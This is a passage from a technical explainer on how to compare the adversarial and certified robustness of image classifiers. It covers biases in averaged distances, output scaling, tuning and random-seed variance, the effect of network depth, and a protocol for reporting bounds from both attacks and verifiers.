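The first row of that table is ordinary accuracy, because the images are unaltered at radius zero. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without it. For example, on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a network that always gives the same answer has a robust accuracy of 10% at every radius.

Averaging the distances over correctly classified images makes networks harder to compare, because each network is then measured on a different set of images. Suppose network P classifies all ten test images correctly, with a distance of 0.05 on eight of them and 0.01 on two difficult ones. Network Q gets the two difficult images wrong and has a distance of 0.045 on the other eight. Q has the higher average, 0.045 compared with 0.042, although P does better on every image.

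Small test sets add sampling error. Testing both networks on the same images reduces the error in the difference between their scores, since a difficult image tends to lower both. It doesn't correct the bias if the test set's designers chose images in a way that favours one network, for example by removing those on which a particular verifier could prove robustness.

### Multiplying the outputs

A raw gradient norm has the same flaw as a raw margin, because it depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying both outputs of the two-neuron network by 10 raises the ℓ∞ norm of the margin's gradient at (1, 0) from 2 to 20. Comparing networks by this norm would make the network look ten times more sensitive, although the distance is still 0.75.

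Training can rescale outputs in the same way, since larger scores lower the cross-entropy on images that the network already classifies correctly. Comparing networks by gradient norm or Lipschitz constant therefore requires dividing the margin by that quantity. CLEVER does this but still ranked ImageNet networks differently than an attack did, so removing the scale does not make an estimate accurate.

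### Tuning and random seeds

Researchers usually compare training methods by training one network with each, and the result depends on how carefully they tuned each one. Most certified training methods have settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing methods at a single setting each is misleading. They compare the methods' Pareto fronts instead. A network is on its method's Pareto front if no other network from that method is better on one of the two accuracies without being worse on the other.

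The search for the fronts allowed each method 300 training runs per dataset and radius. An optimisation program chose the settings for each run based on earlier results. Linear and interval bounds gave the certified accuracy during the search, and α,β-CROWN checked a selection of the best networks at the end.

Much of the progress reported in earlier papers came from tuning. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the published certified accuracies were 53.97% for CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, and 63.24% for MTL-IBP. With equal tuning, comparable networks reached 59.86% and 63.99%, so the gap shrank from 9.3 points to 4.1. At 8/255, both old and new methods produced some of the best trade-offs between certified and ordinary accuracy. IBP reached 35.35% certified and 50.98% ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 35.27% and 54.18%.

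To match earlier work, Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by their results on the test images, which they acknowledge is a weakness of the search. When they repeated the search using images held back from the training set, the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. Certified accuracies from researchers who tune on the test set are probably too high, and a comparison is unfair if only one side tunes this way.

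The random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images, can also matter. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images with a five-minute limit per image.

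| ℓ∞ radius | Mean share proved | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. Le and Cao compare the spread in certified shares with the gains in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest gains were between 2 and 10 points, and Le and Cao conclude that such results are probably unconvincing.

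That conclusion goes too far. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to make proofs easier, and tested their networks at radii where the share proved robust was falling steeply. Salman and colleagues found that an ordinary MNIST network kept about 80% accuracy under attack at radius 0.03, four times as large. Much of the spread therefore probably reflects how hard each network was to verify rather than how robust it was. Seeds seem to matter far less in networks trained for certification. Kaulen and colleagues trained each of their selected settings three times and found standard deviations of at most about half a point, so a gain of half a point would mean little, but two points would be well outside that variation.

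Le and Cao also tested whether seeds that score well on some images score well on others. They split the 100 images into halves and compared the networks' shares on each. The correlation was above 0.96 at every radius on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 on photographs of the surface of Mars, where the task was to recognise frost. On the Mars photographs, picking the seed with the best certified score would therefore do little to improve the score on new images.

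### Are deeper networks less robust?

Certified radii often shrink as layers are added, but proofs also get looser with depth, so a smaller radius alone doesn't show that a deeper network is easier to fool. The rewritten two-neuron network has one more layer and a smaller CROWN radius than the original, but exactly the same robustness.

*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies the question theoretically, using an average measure instead of the minimum distortion. The network's gradient is multiplied by a change to the input to predict how far the outputs move, and the size of that movement is averaged over random inputs, random changes of ℓ2 size at most ε, and random initial weights. A lower value means a more stable network.

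For He initialisation, a common way to draw the starting weights of ReLU networks, they prove that the measure divided by ε is at most a constant times

√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d),

where L is the number of layers, m the width of each hidden layer, d the number of inputs and o the number of outputs. For 784 inputs, 10 outputs and a width of 1,000, this expression is about 13 with 10 layers and 89 with 20, so depth hurts. The effect of width changes direction. The expression grows with the width up to half the cube of the depth, which is 500 neurons for 10 layers, and then falls towards √(o/d), where depth no longer matters.

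LeCun initialisation, an older scheme, starts with smaller weights, which gives the bound an extra factor of (1/√2)^(L−2). In the same example, the bound falls from 0.83 with 10 layers to 0.17 with 20. Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth helps robustness under LeCun initialisation and hurts it under He initialisation.

But the weights in the two schemes differ only by a factor of √2. The networks in the analysis have no bias terms, so multiplying every weight in 20 layers by √2 multiplies the outputs by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, without changing any of the answers. So before training, a LeCun network and its rescaled He counterpart have the same minimum distortions. The measure doesn't divide by the margin, so the apparent benefit of depth may come from shrinking outputs. Zhu and colleagues note that the signal in a LeCun network weakens with each layer, which makes deep ones hard to train.

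Other assumptions limit what the theorem implies for practical networks. It covers fully connected ReLU networks, inputs of length 1 and "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. When training changes the weights substantially, Zhu and colleagues could bound the measure only for two-layer networks, so they have no result on the effect of depth in that case. The measure also uses random changes to the input, so it provides little evidence about resistance to an attacker.

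The results are also upper bounds, and better proofs alone have reduced the harm that theorists attribute to depth from exponential to polynomial. For one standard initialisation, a 2021 bound by Huang and colleagues grows by a factor of 2.8 with each layer. Another 2021 bound, by Wu and colleagues, grows with at most about the square of the depth, and the bound by Zhu and colleagues grows more slowly still.

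Few experiments vary only depth. Weng and colleagues came close when they tested Fast-Lin on MNIST networks of different depths. The certified radii shrank as depth increased, but the attack distances barely changed, which suggests that the proofs became looser rather than that the networks became much less robust.

In a preliminary comparison in 2026, Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best settings of five-, seven- and nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with narrow and wide versions of the seven-layer one. The wide seven-layer network gave very strong results throughout. For both MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, one five-layer network was also on the front, and none of the networks they single out had nine layers. This agrees with the earlier finding of Mao, Müller and colleagues that interval training works best at about seven layers.

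In both experiments, the networks were trained for certification and scored by what a verifier could prove. Networks with nine layers may score worse because training has to keep the ranges narrow through more layers, or because the verifier finishes fewer proofs. Kaulen and colleagues used a limit of 300 seconds and warn that it may favour smaller networks. A decisive experiment would train networks of several depths with the same method and several seeds, match their ordinary accuracy, and compare attack results as well as proofs.

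There is good evidence so far that depth makes robustness harder to measure. It is still unclear whether depth also reduces robustness, but this probably depends on the network's width and how it was trained.

### Reporting a comparison

Most of these problems are avoidable if evaluators publish bounds from both sides and enough detail to repeat the test:

1. Fix the norm, the units, several radii and the test images before testing any network. Keep misclassified images in the count, and choose all training settings on other images.
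2. Run the same strong attack on every network at each radius, and add an attack designed for the network if it shows signs of gradient masking. The share of images that survive is the highest possible robust accuracy.
3. Run the same complete verifier on the surviving images. Report the share it proves, the share it refutes and the share it leaves unresolved.
4. State the verifier's version and settings, the hardware and the time limit per image.
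5. If the aim is to compare training methods or depths rather than two finished networks, repeat the test for several seeds and report the spread.

One network then ranks above another at a given radius only if its proved share is higher than the share of images on which the other survives attack. Applied to P and Q, such a report might look like this:

| Radius | P, proved | P, survived attack | Q, proved | Q, survived attack | More robust |
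|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 89% | 74% | 76% | P |
| 0.02 | 52% | 63% | 61% | 68% | undecided |
| 0.03 | 14% | 30% | 46% | 57% | Q |

At 0.02, Q is ahead on both measures, but P could be as high as 63% and Q as low as 61%. A longer time limit or a better attack could show which network is more robust. These ranges describe only the images tested, so a narrow lead on a small test set could disappear on new images.
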